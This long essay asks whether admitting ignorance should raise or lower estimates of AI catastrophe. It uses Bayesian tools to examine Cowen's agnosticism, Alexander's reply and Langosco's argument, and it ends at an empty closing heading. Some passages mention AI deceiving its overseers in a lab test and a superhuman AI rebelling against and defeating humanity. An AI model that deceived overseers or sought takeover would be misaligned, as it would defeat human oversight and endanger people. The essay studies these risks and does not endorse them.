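# Does Admitting Ignorance Change the Probability of an AI Catastrophe?

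## What the claim says and the theorem behind it

Some people who study artificial intelligence think advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently take control of events away from humans. Either outcome would be an AI catastrophe. Estimates of its probability, often called "p(doom)", range from less than 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become and whether its developers can control it, but some is about ignorance. Nobody has lived through the arrival of machines more capable than people, and almost everyone accepts that it would bring surprises, but people draw opposite conclusions from that shared admission.

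In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that our ignorance about AI's effects is a reason to lower high estimates of extinction risk. He writes that nobody at the start of the printing press had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same is true of AI. He therefore takes a position of "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", including extinction by AI.

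A rival argument draws on engineering. An online essay, *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, divides undertakings into those that succeed by default and those that fail by default. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human intelligence in every domain.) Bridges and skyscrapers mostly stand because people have long experience of building them. First attempts, such as test launches of rockets, fail by default, and so do systems that a competent adversary is trying to break. Anyone who puts the first AGI in the second group will take ignorance about it as a reason to worry.

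The claim under test is that admitting ignorance changes a person's estimate only if there is a reason to think the unknown possibilities lean one way, or if their stated number left those possibilities out. If that is right, Cowen's agnosticism doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe unless he adds a reason to expect unforeseen developments to be safer than foreseen ones. Likewise, the rocket argument doesn't raise it unless somebody shows that AGI is more like a rocket than a bridge.

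The effect of admitting ignorance also depends on which probability is meant. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, another online essay, argues that dangers nobody has identified, including dangers from technology that does not exist yet, should make us more concerned about humanity's survival over the next century or longer. It also lists several reasons to discount this argument, but finds only one of them compelling. If the argument succeeds, it raises the total chance of extinction, but it does not raise the chance of extinction by AI unless the unidentified dangers involve AI. If anything, it slightly lowers the chance of extinction by AI, because something else might cause extinction first.

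### Credence, catch-all, asymmetry

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes a claim. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in AI catastrophe thinks it as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. An unconceived possibility is an outcome, mechanism or argument that nobody in the discussion has yet thought of. The Wars of Religion are one past example. Cowen connects them with the printing press, but nobody foresaw them when Gutenberg began printing.

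Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists should divide their credence among the hypotheses that somebody has seriously proposed and one more, that all of these are false. He called this last hypothesis the catch-all, as *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* recounts. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* uses it to explain what can go wrong with inference by elimination. A scientist who rules out every theory but one may conclude that the remaining theory is true, but this does not follow if there are plausible theories that nobody has thought of. The same problem affects both sides of the argument about AI. Refuting every known catastrophe scenario does not show that AI is safe, and refuting every known safety plan does not show that it will kill us.

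Applied to AI, the catch-all is the hypothesis "something not on our list". The list consists of whole courses of events, good and bad, and exactly one of them happens unless something off the list does. The catch-all therefore includes unimagined ways to keep control of AI as well as unimagined ways to lose it. In *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), an exchange between statisticians posted on the blog Error Statistics, one speaker allowed that a "something else" hypothesis can complete any list, and that it works well enough if you can tell yourself in good faith that something else is rather improbable. That condition is easy to meet when the question is the melting point of a metal. Few people could meet it for the next fifty years of AI, so the contents of the catch-all matter a great deal here.

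A reason for asymmetry is evidence or an argument that catastrophe is more likely, or less likely, given the possibilities we haven't conceived of than given the ones we have. The symmetry assumption is that, without such a reason, the unconceived possibilities do not change the estimated probability of catastrophe.

The economist Frank Knight is usually cited to support the objection that numbers don't belong in a case like this, but his account of uncertainty is compatible with having a credence. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to belong to such a group. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory, and AI catastrophe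 fits the definition even better. He counted "estimates" as a third kind of probability, beside the calculated and the statistical, and stressed that the businessman judges both a probability and how far to trust that judgment. He added that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is at issue. He did deny that such estimates have any objective standing. Some later writers prefer to replace the single number with a range, called an imprecise credence.

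### Conservation of expected evidence

Let H be the claim that an AI catastrophe will happen, and E something a person might observe next year. Either they observe E or they don't, so the probability of H splits in two:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. For someone who revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, it is the credence they will hold once they have seen E. The right-hand side is therefore the average of the two credences they might hold next year, weighted by how likely they think each is. The left-hand side is the credence they hold now. To see the balance in terms of gains and losses, use the fact that P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, then subtract:

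P(H)P(E) + P(H)P(not E) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)]P(E) + [P(H|not E) − P(H)]P(not E)

The possible rise, multiplied by its probability, exactly offsets the possible fall multiplied by its own.

Suppose someone's credence in catastrophe is 0.2, and a laboratory is about to test whether its newest model deceives the people who oversee it. She thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the test will find deception, and that finding it would raise her credence to 0.5. Her credence after a clean result must then be 0.1, because 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. If she would still be at 0.2 after a clean result, she has made a mistake. Either finding deception would raise her credence less than she thinks, or she should already be above 0.2.

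Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, named the theorem in a 2007 blog post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They took an evil life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, because witches pretend to be good. Both fear and calm in prison also showed guilt. Each inference might persuade someone who heard it alone, but they can't all be right, because if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, an evil life must be evidence against it. Someone makes the same mistake about AI by counting a deceptive model as a sign of danger and an honest-seeming model as a sign of better-hidden deception, or by taking a quiet year as proof that AI is safe and a serious accident as proof that society learns from accidents.

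The theorem is much older than its name. The law of total expectation says that the average of a quantity equals the average of its conditional averages: E[X] = E[E[X|Y]]. The theorem is the special case where X is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. Statisticians call a sequence of credences with this property a martingale, a term from the mathematics of fair games. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) point back to a 1974 treatise by the statistician Bruno de Finetti and to papers by Michael Goldstein in 1983 and Bas van Fraassen in 1984. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a statistics blog post, also credits Goldstein.

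Metodiev and colleagues give an example that clears up a common misreading of the theorem. An analyst watches repeated trials that end in success or failure. She begins with equal credence in two hypotheses: that the chance of success is exactly one half, or that it could be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Five successes in a row bring her credence in the second hypothesis to 16/19, about 0.84. The sixth trial has an 80 per cent chance of success, which would raise her credence by about 0.06, and a 20 per cent chance of failure, which would lower it by about 0.24. So she can be fairly sure that her credence is about to rise and still have no reason to raise it now. The theorem fixes the average change in her credence but not the most likely direction, so somebody who says "I expect I'll be more worried in a year" has not yet contradicted themselves.

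The theorem also doesn't rule out that people who are right will tend to find evidence for their view. In the blog post's example, two equally probable models could explain some data. If the first is true, its probability rises on average from 0.50 to 0.60, and if it is false, its probability falls on average to 0.40. The analyst doesn't know which is the case, so her expectation stays at 0.50.

Someone who believes there are surely arguments about AI catastrophe they haven't heard has reason to expect their credence to change, perhaps by a lot, but no reason to change it today. If thinking about future evidence does make them want to change it, Metodiev and colleagues say, then the hypotheses they started from were faulty or incomplete. People who bring up unknown unknowns about AI usually have incomplete hypotheses in mind, and that case requires a separate formula.

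### Putting a weight on what is not on the list

Let u be the weight a person puts on unconceived possibilities, q the chance of catastrophe given them, and r the chance of catastrophe given the conceived ones. Since what happens is either on the list or off it, the overall probability is

p = (1 − u)r + uq

which rearranges to p = r + u(q − r). Raising u moves p by (q − r) for each unit of weight. In this formula r is a within-model probability, what the argument yields if you take its assumptions as true, and p is the all-things-considered probability, which also allows for the chance that the model is wrong or incomplete. A reason for asymmetry is a reason to think that q and r differ, and the symmetry assumption sets them equal.

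Suppose someone's listed scenarios give r = 0.2. The table shows her overall probability for three values of q as she grows less sure that her list is complete.

| Weight on the unconceived (u) | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.185 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.125 |

If q is 0.2, the same as r, her answer stays the same however much ignorance she admits. If she sets q at 0.5 because she thinks surprises from powerful machines are mostly bad, each extra tenth of weight on her ignorance adds 0.03. If she sets q at 0.05 because she thinks the world has more defences than anyone has listed, each extra tenth subtracts 0.015. Her result can never pass q. The effect of each tenth depends on the gap between q and r, which admitting ignorance does not change.

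The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to choose between them. It doesn't by itself justify her setting q = 0.5, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Dividing them into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives catastrophe a probability of one half, but dividing them into "extinction", "loss of control" and "neither" gives it two thirds. Knight had already warned against simply assuming that unknown causes obey a law of indifference.

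The formula's nearest ancestor concerns arguments that may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were writing about disasters that scientists consider very improbable, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. They asked what a reader should make of a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability that the catastrophe X occurs if its argument A is sound. The reader wants

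P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. A study of biomedical papers estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the best ones get.

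Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that extra uncertainty might just as well lower the probability. They say this is right for an arbitrary risk. It fails in their cases because the starting estimate is so extreme. When r is one in a billion, practically any value of q is larger. When the estimate is extremely high, doubt about the argument lowers it instead. An extreme estimate therefore gives a reason to expect uncertainty to push the probability in one direction. An estimate of 0.2 gives little or no such reason, because there is plenty of room on both sides, so anyone who starts there has to find one elsewhere.

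### Three things people call admitting ignorance

People use the phrase for three different acts, and a good deal of confusion comes from doing one of them while defending another.

Sometimes they mean learning something, such as finding out that forecasters have a bad record on questions like this one, or hearing a strong argument for the first time. That is new evidence, so conservation of expected evidence applies. The 2026 forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* gives an example. Its author had been giving great weight to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, who think AI catastrophe very unlikely. The superforecasters had put a 2.3 per cent chance on AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and AI did reach it. The author cites that miss as a reason to trust them less, which is reasonable as long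 as a correct forecast would have been a reason to trust them more.

Sometimes they mean giving the catch-all more weight, as in "I used to think our scenarios covered nearly everything, and now I think they cover two thirds." Then p = (1 − u)r + uq applies, and p changes by the change in u times (q − r). In the table, going from u = 0.1 to u = 0.3 adds 0.06 if q is 0.5 and subtracts 0.03 if q is 0.05. Conservation of expected evidence still applies. If a discovery persuaded someone to raise u, then before the discovery they should not have expected p to rise or fall on average.

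Sometimes people use "admitting ignorance" to mean correcting a number that never included unconceived possibilities. The same formula applies, with u starting from zero, but the correction is not a change of mind. A person can hold the same view throughout and merely stop reporting r as though it were p.

Estimates often leave out possibilities nobody has conceived of, and not always through carelessness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether particular systems, including AI systems, are conscious by averaging over a set of theories weighted by credence. This treats the set as exhaustive. The paper concedes that it isn't, and says the resulting probabilities reflect current theories and not the full range of possibilities. It considers reserving some credence for an unknown theory, but finds no clear way to decide how probable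 that theory is or what it would predict. In the formula's terms, it can settle neither u nor q, so it reports r and labels it as such. It also suggests that some of its broader categories already cover many theories nobody has formulated. Correcting such an estimate later could raise or lower it.

Other omissions can bias an estimate in only one direction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached his estimate by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises. He says such estimates are lower bounds, because power-seeking AI could also cause a catastrophe without all the premises being true. The multiplication gives every other route to catastrophe a probability of zero, and since probabilities are never negative, including those routes can only raise the total. Conversely, multiplying the chances that each known safeguard fails makes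 the probability of doom too high, because it leaves out any safeguard nobody has listed.

The forum post shows how large these corrections can get. Its author went through eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", at least one of which a person must accept to reject doom, and multiplied the probabilities. The first result was an "inside view" of 37.5 per cent. This "seemed far too high", so the author cut it more than tenfold, to 3.38 per cent, to allow for biases and outside factors that the model did not capture well. A year later the author called that cut a mistake. The new inside view is 42.22 per cent. The all-things-considered figure is 17.42 per cent, a weighted average that gives 40 per cent of the weight to the new inside view and 60 per cent to the superforecasters' 0.88 per cent.

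That sum has the form p = (1 − u)r + uq, with u = 0.6, r = 0.4222 and q = 0.0088. Here q is the superforecasters' estimate for a slightly different event, a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The author's modesty about the model accounts for u, but the low value of q is a separate judgment based on the superforecasters' track record. The earlier adjustment worked the same way, but it also relied on two other considerations that both happened to lower the estimate: past prophecies of doom had failed, and AI developers and officials had not seemed alarmed. The author has since dropped both and lowered the superforecasters' weight from 80 per cent to 60. The adjustment is still large, but it now divides the inside view by about 2.4, compared with about 11 before.

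### Where the theorem stops

Conservation of expected evidence applies only to coherent credences, meaning those that obey the laws of probability and that their holder revises by Bayes' rule. Many real credences meet neither condition, but there is a strong case for wanting them to. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) gives several arguments for this, one of which concerns consistency over time. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in a claim and knows for certain that tomorrow it will be 0.1. Today she is willing to pay £20 for a ticket worth £100 if the claim is true, and tomorrow she will be willing to sell it for £10. If she makes both trades, she loses £10 whether or not the claim is true, and she could have predicted the loss when she bought the ticket.

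The theorem also assumes a fixed list of possibilities. Metodiev and colleagues build this into their statement of the principle, which holds once the rival accounts of the world "have been completely specified" and have their probabilities. The theorem averages only over outcomes that were on the list at the start. If a person's list has no catch-all and she thinks of a new way for AI to go wrong, she has no earlier probability for having that idea, so her old credences don't determine what the new total should be. Her total can rise with each new idea without violating the theorem. A catch-all lets her set aside probability for such ideas in advance, but it helps only as far as she had some idea of what q was, and q is a guess about possibilities that she has, by definition, not thought of.

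## Tyler Cowen's appeal to uncertainty and Scott Alexander's reply

*Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) first appeared on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, on 27 March, less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Cowen writes that nearly every living American has spent a lifetime "outside of history", under American hegemony and without any truly radical change in technology. He thinks AI is about to end that, and he regards almost everything people say about AI, hopeful or gloomy, as a way of coping. In his view, forecasters can predict the short run imperfectly, but nobody is good at predicting the longer run, and the people who first burned coal had no better idea of what was coming than the first printers did.

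Cowen expects AI to do plenty of harm. He notes that the printing press helped spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler as well as the scientific revolution. Still, he would take the press again "in a heartbeat", thinks humanity was right to go ahead with fire, and expects AI to do far more good than harm.

Cowen thinks the pessimists have talked themselves into "an illusion of predictability". He argues that destruction is easier to describe ("boom!") than what holds a society together, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate get gloomier the longer they do it. He says extinction by AI is possible but "distant", as is every other future anyone might imagine.

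### A probability, a rule or a policy

If "distant" means improbable, the many scenarios that end in extinction can each be distant while their combined probability is large. In a raffle with a thousand tickets, each ticket is a distant possibility, yet the chance that the winning number is even is one half. Likewise, if there are a thousand equally likely futures, each is very unlikely whether humanity dies in three of them or in three hundred.

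In the formula p = (1 − u)r + uq, someone who thinks all the scenarios on her list are improbable, even taken together, has put most of her credence in the catch-all, so u is close to 1 and p is close to q. Suppose she gives the whole list 5 per cent of her credence and thinks a listed scenario would end in catastrophe nine times in ten. If she thinks one unconceived future in a hundred would end in catastrophe, p is about 0.05. If she thinks one in three would, p is about 0.36, and if she thinks nine in ten would, p is 0.9. Cowen's radical agnosticism therefore gives the pessimists' scenarios little weight, but it leaves p depending almost entirely on q. His argument for a low q is that fire and printing turned out well. This is the right kind of argument, since it gives a reason to expect surprises to be survivable, but it is weak, because he picked both cases in hindsight and printing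 could not have killed everyone.

Parts of the essay read more like advice about which arguments to trust. Cowen thinks it is a mistake to argue with the pessimists on their own terms, and says that at some point your "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to take over. Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper both doubted, on different grounds, that anyone could foresee the course of a whole society. Cowen makes fun of nine-part arguments that rest on eight new concepts from an eleven-year-old forum discussion. The same month his blog carried *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post in which the psychologist complains of long chains of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". The post describes Pinker as harsh but not far wrong.

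The good idea here is that an argument for catastrophe is evidence of catastrophe only if people would be less likely to come up with it in a world that was going to be fine. If clever people would produce a persuasive nine-part case for doom in either world, hearing one shouldn't change your credence. But this rule doesn't determine your starting credence, and it applies equally to long arguments for safety.

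Cowen may mainly be recommending that we go ahead with AI. He imagines somebody asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the quiet decades are ending anyway. The only question, in his view, is whether we get something in return. He thinks we might get cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks and a longer American lead over China, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement to wait. He does support work on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and has funded some of it. He still held this view in March 2026, when The Free Press ran his article *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, in which he warns the American government against slowing AI when its enemies won't.

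This argument can hold even if catastrophe is likely, but only if hurrying makes it no more likely than going slowly would, or if the benefits of hurrying outweigh the added risk. If the probability were 0.3 with America hurrying and 0.2 with it going slowly, the end of the quiet decades would not offset the extra 0.1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered Cowen passage by passage, made a similar point using Cowen's own example of a plane. If everyone has to fly one day, he argued, that is a reason to work on air safety before boarding. He allowed that racing China might turn out to be the less dangerous choice, but said people should then choose it while openly acknowledging the risk, rather than treat an undefined risk as nearly zero.

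### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, read the essay as a claim about probability. His reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, names the inference that because nobody has any idea how something will go, it will be fine. He says people used to reason this way about when human-level AI would arrive. They had no idea, so they assumed it was decades off, and then GPT-4 appeared.

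Alexander paraphrases Cowen as saying "It'll be fine". Cowen never writes this, and readers who think he is defending a policy will find the label unfair, but it does fit his step from "nobody can foresee this" to "extinction is a distant possibility". Alexander says he had trouble working out the strongest version of that step, so he makes three guesses and tests them on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen next, and hardly anybody would find that reassuring.

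Cowen may be relying on a low base rate. Things that kill all of humanity are very rare, so without a strong argument to the contrary we should say that AI probably won't. In the online essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptic argues explicitly that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate "ought to start from zero". The sceptic presumably means a very small number. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence, so no evidence could raise an estimate that started at exactly zero.

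There is no record of alien starships, or of AI that outstrips people, so whether the probability is small depends on which other record we use to estimate it. Alexander points out that there have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near 0 per cent. But a more intelligent species has also succeeded an older one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and by his count the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a rate near 100 per cent. Bloggers in his circle call trading such comparisons back and forth "reference class tennis".

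The estimate depends heavily on the choice of class. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will be fatal by adding one imaginary fatal case and one imaginary harmless case to the record. That gives 1/102, or about 1 per cent, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93 per cent, for the species. A person who isn't sure which class AI belongs to can take a weighted average of the two. To reach 33 per cent, Alexander's own figure at the time, she has to give the species about 35 per cent of the weight. To reach 5 per cent, she has to give them about 4 per cent. The difference between the two figures therefore comes mostly from different views of how far AI is a new kind of agent rather than a new kind of tool, which long lists of past inventions won't settle.

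Both records are flawed as evidence. If some invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to add it to the list, so a count of zero was guaranteed. The species are also an imperfect comparison, because none of them designed its successor and some "extinct" populations may have evolved into the next one. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten attacked the more general idea that the smarter species always wins. One of them pointed out that humans are a single data point, and that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but couldn't wipe out the mice around them. He thought that human intelligence differs in kind from animal intelligence, and that AI would need a further difference in kind, which he saw no sign of, to do to us what we have done to animals.

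Alexander also wonders whether Cowen means that you must treat a claim as false until someone proves it. He recalls doctors early in the Covid pandemic who found no study showing that the virus spread between people and told the public to relax, although no study showed that it didn't. Scepticism about a cancer drug without evidence makes sense, because most substances don't cure cancer. The doctors had no comparable fact about new viruses, or at least didn't cite one.

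### Counting the ways a starship visit could end

Alexander's other guess is that Cowen is counting outcomes. If the future could go a hundred ways and we die in one of them, the chance of dying is 1 per cent. Alexander lists seven endings for the starship and says there are dozens more. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, convert us to their religion or get uranium for their reactor. They might be on their way to colonise Venus, they might have died long ago and left the ship drifting, or they might kill everyone. Counting this way, a list of a hundred endings would make the ship seem 99 per cent safe, and adding another hundred harmless ones would make it seem safer still. Alexander objects that the endings aren't equally specific or equally likely. Aliens whose religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years are a much narrower possibility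 than aliens who want to study us, so the two shouldn't count equally.

He is objecting to the principle of indifference, whose answers depend on how someone divides the possibilities. In the starship example, the same ignorance can give a probability anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent.

| List of endings | Number of endings | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies; not everyone dies | 2 | 50% |
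| Empty ship; crew that spares us; crew that kills us | 3 | 33% |
| Alexander's seven | 7 | 14% |
| The seven, with the fatal one split into attack, infection, engine accident and mining of the Earth | 10 | 40% |
| A hundred, one of them fatal | 100 | 1% |

Each of the five lists is as complete as anyone else's and contains no mistakes, and all five rely on the same facts about the aliens. The principle works for dice because we know that the six faces are physically alike, which gives us a reason to divide the outcomes into six. We know nothing comparable about a visit from a starship or the arrival of machines smarter than we are, so we have no such reason to divide their outcomes one way rather than another.

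Pessimists can also argue by counting possibilities. Mowshowitz argued that if Cowen were truly agnostic, he should consider all the possible arrangements of matter, or all the possible advanced minds and what they might want. Most of those would be worthless or worse by human standards, so someone with no idea which we'll get should expect disaster. This argument counts more fatal outcomes than the starship list but fails for the same reason, since the future won't be picked at random from all the possible arrangements of matter.

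Mowshowitz has another argument that doesn't depend on counting. He thinks something smarter and faster than people, easy to copy and directed at a goal will tend to end up in control, even if most of the details in any particular story are wrong. This is a claim about q, because it gives a reason to expect futures that nobody has described to go badly. An opponent can dispute it on its merits, for instance by asking whether many such systems would keep one another in check.

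### Are bloxors greeblic?

Alexander concludes that if you are totally uncertain about a statement (his example is "are bloxors greeblic?"), you should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Anyone who gives a different figure can't justify it by uncertainty alone and has to present a specific case.

The rule has some justification for a single claim about nonsense words, but it contradicts itself when applied to several. You have no reason to favour "bloxors are greeblic" over its denial, and the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so each gets 50. You know just as little about whether bloxors are greeblic and frindled, so that also gets 50 per cent, as does the claim that they are greeblic and not frindled. Those are the only two ways to be greeblic, so the probability that bloxors are greeblic is now 100 per cent instead of 50. To avoid this, you have to decide which statements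 the rule covers. That is the same decision as how to divide up the possible endings of the starship visit, and ignorance gives you no basis for making it.

The rule does no better with statements that we understand. It gives 50 per cent to both "AI will have killed everyone by 2040" and "AI will have killed everyone by 2100". The second includes the first, so the rule implies that there is no chance of this happening between those dates, a confident view that someone who claims to know nothing cannot justify.

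An estimate of 50 per cent can also be a considered judgment. In a discussion of whether Vladimir Putin would use small nuclear weapons, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten distinguished someone who says 50 per cent about everything, out of ignorance, from someone who has ranked many events by likelihood and found that this one belongs in the middle. A single good piece of evidence should change the first person's estimate a lot and the second's only a little.

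Alexander's objection to Cowen holds even if total ignorance doesn't imply a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, because ignorance doesn't justify calling the risk "distant" either. He asks what number "distant" stands for, and suggests that the word lets Cowen sound as though he takes the risk seriously while telling readers not to worry. The question is reasonable because Cowen expects the good to outweigh the bad, and that expectation depends on a view about how likely the worst outcome is.

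### What Cowen and Alexander have relied on since

Cowen later forecast more than his 2023 essay seems to permit. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces a summary of a keynote in which he predicts that AI will change jobs radically without mass unemployment, and that "human bottlenecks" will limit its effect on economic growth to a rise from about 2 per cent a year to about 2.5. This is a medium-term prediction about a radical technology, which he had said nobody was good at making. It also supports his side better than agnosticism did. If people and institutions slow down everything AI does, there will be more time to notice and correct trouble, including kinds nobody has thought of. It is unclear how far this lowers the chance of catastrophe, since a system that is slow to transform hospitals could still break into computers quickly.

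According to a description of the podcast interview *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (EconTalk, 2023), Cowen also said that worriers need a more convincing case and are too ready to give up freedom because of an uncertain risk. The political columnist Matthew Yglesias reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026) that by September 2026 Cowen was challenging them to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias replied that the safety-minded people he knows have given him very good investment advice, which was to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this might kill everyone. Only the first belief shows up in share prices, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Cowen's challenge can therefore test what worriers think about the pace of AI, but it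 is a poor test of their belief that AI might kill everyone, which is the part of their view he finds least convincing.

Alexander's 33 per cent doesn't follow from ignorance either, and he never claimed that it did. He wrote that forming a belief takes work and that he had thought about the question a lot. Other people had too, and Astral Codex Ten (2023) had listed their estimates two days before Cowen's essay came out: 2 per cent from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 10 to 20 from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, 35 from the forecaster Eli Lifland and apparently more than 90 from Yudkowsky. They weren't all answering quite the same question, but their estimates differ so widely that having thought about it is weak support for any one number unless readers can examine the reasoning.

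Alexander explained more of his reasoning in June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. By then he thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop would want to eliminate us. He would raise it to 50 per cent if companies worked on safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. His main reason for the lower number is that millions of copies of an AI no smarter than the best human researchers might solve alignment before any AI becomes that powerful. He also finds today's chatbots surprisingly friendly.

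On the pessimistic side, Alexander says that value systems like ours are "a tiny fraction of the space of possible value systems", so AIs will probably end up with different ones. He rejected similar reasoning about the starship. The argument also assumes that training produces a more or less random value system, and his optimistic arguments are mostly reasons to think that it doesn't.

He admits that his number is rough. He writes that a 40 per cent chance of an international pause ought perhaps to lower it to 12 per cent, but he stays at 20 because he thinks pauses are likelier in worlds that were already safer and that a pause mostly delays the danger. He also admits that he may be attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, was still citing a range of one in five to one in three that November. Robbins (2026),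 in the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such odds as "moods with decimal points". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Hinton's admission is much the same as Cowen's, though Cowen would think his number too high.

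*My AI Opinions* also gives a good example of how to handle one's own ignorance. Alexander suspects that he is more hopeful about alignment than most people in the field because he doesn't understand its techniques well enough to see their flaws. He doesn't raise his 20 per cent estimate, because although most of the specialists are more worried than he is, most other AI experts, the general public and common sense are less worried, and he gives the two sides about equal weight. A reader who trusts the specialists more should end up above 20 per cent, and one who thinks that worried people are more likely to become specialists might end up below it.

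## A 99 per cent forecast cut to 90 for model error

Alexander could leave his estimate alone because some of the people he defers to would raise it and others would lower it. But when someone's reasoning leads to 99 per cent, almost any doubt about that reasoning lowers the figure. Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, worked through such a case in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, the essay that divides undertakings into those that succeed by default and those that fail by default. He published it on the forum LessWrong and cross-posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 June 2023.

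Langosco begins with an argument he had often overheard. Alice thinks people are on course to build AGI without knowing how to control it or how to persuade one another not to build it. Every plausible scenario she has come across ends in a takeover, so her estimate is high. Bob replies that people are bad at predicting new technologies, so her estimate has to come down. Langosco had seen this exchange with Alice at about 10 per cent and Bob at 0.5, and also with Alice at 90 and Bob at 10, so the same 10 per cent was treated as overconfident in one conversation and humble in the other. A general remark about prediction can't justify both of Bob's figures, and Langosco sees no particular reason why it should cap an estimate at 80 per cent rather than 1 or 0.1.

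### Unsure of the details, sure of the result

In his view Alice and Bob agree about how unpredictable the future is. They disagree about which kind of undertaking AGI is. A modern airliner usually crashes only when several things go wrong together, such as bad weather, a garbled radio message and a pilot who skips the checklist. A new computer program usually crashes the first time anyone runs it, and it would still crash if the programmer had caught the first bug, because there is a second. Failure of this sort is overdetermined, and that is how Alice can be unsure of nearly every detail and fairly sure of the result. Langosco's example is the people who in February 2020 gave Covid a 90 per cent chance of becoming a disaster. They got many details wrong and the outcome right. (He chose the case afterwards, which is also the trouble with Cowen's printing press.)

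Bob's supporters made the good point that he doubts the premises on which Alice bases her confidence. One commenter compared Alice to somebody worrying about whether anyone could defuse a huge bomb made from a hypothetical chemical, and Bob to somebody wondering whether anyone can make the chemical. Another, titotal, split Alice's forecast into four steps: people develop highly intelligent AI, it rebels, it beats us, and it then decides to kill or enslave us. To be 90 per cent sure of the whole sequence, Alice has to be about 97 per cent sure of each step. Langosco objected that this holds only if the steps are independent, but agreed that multiplying the figures was fine after titotal explained that each was conditional on the earlier steps.

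They then compared the steps. Langosco was least sure that anyone would build far-superhuman AI in the next thirty years or so, but thought a rebellion by such a system would almost certainly succeed. Titotal thought development was the most likely step and an AI victory "vastly unlikely". This is a disagreement about AI, and either of them could change the other's mind with evidence.

Langosco also thinks people should attach their uncertainty to particular parts of their picture. He doesn't know how the first AI to surpass human scientists will behave, and this makes him more pessimistic, because a safety plan that relies on specific assumptions about its behavior will probably fail. He doubts that governments will agree to a ban that delays AGI by more than ten years, but he isn't sure, and this makes him more optimistic than he would be if he were certain they'd do nothing.

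### What the cut assumes

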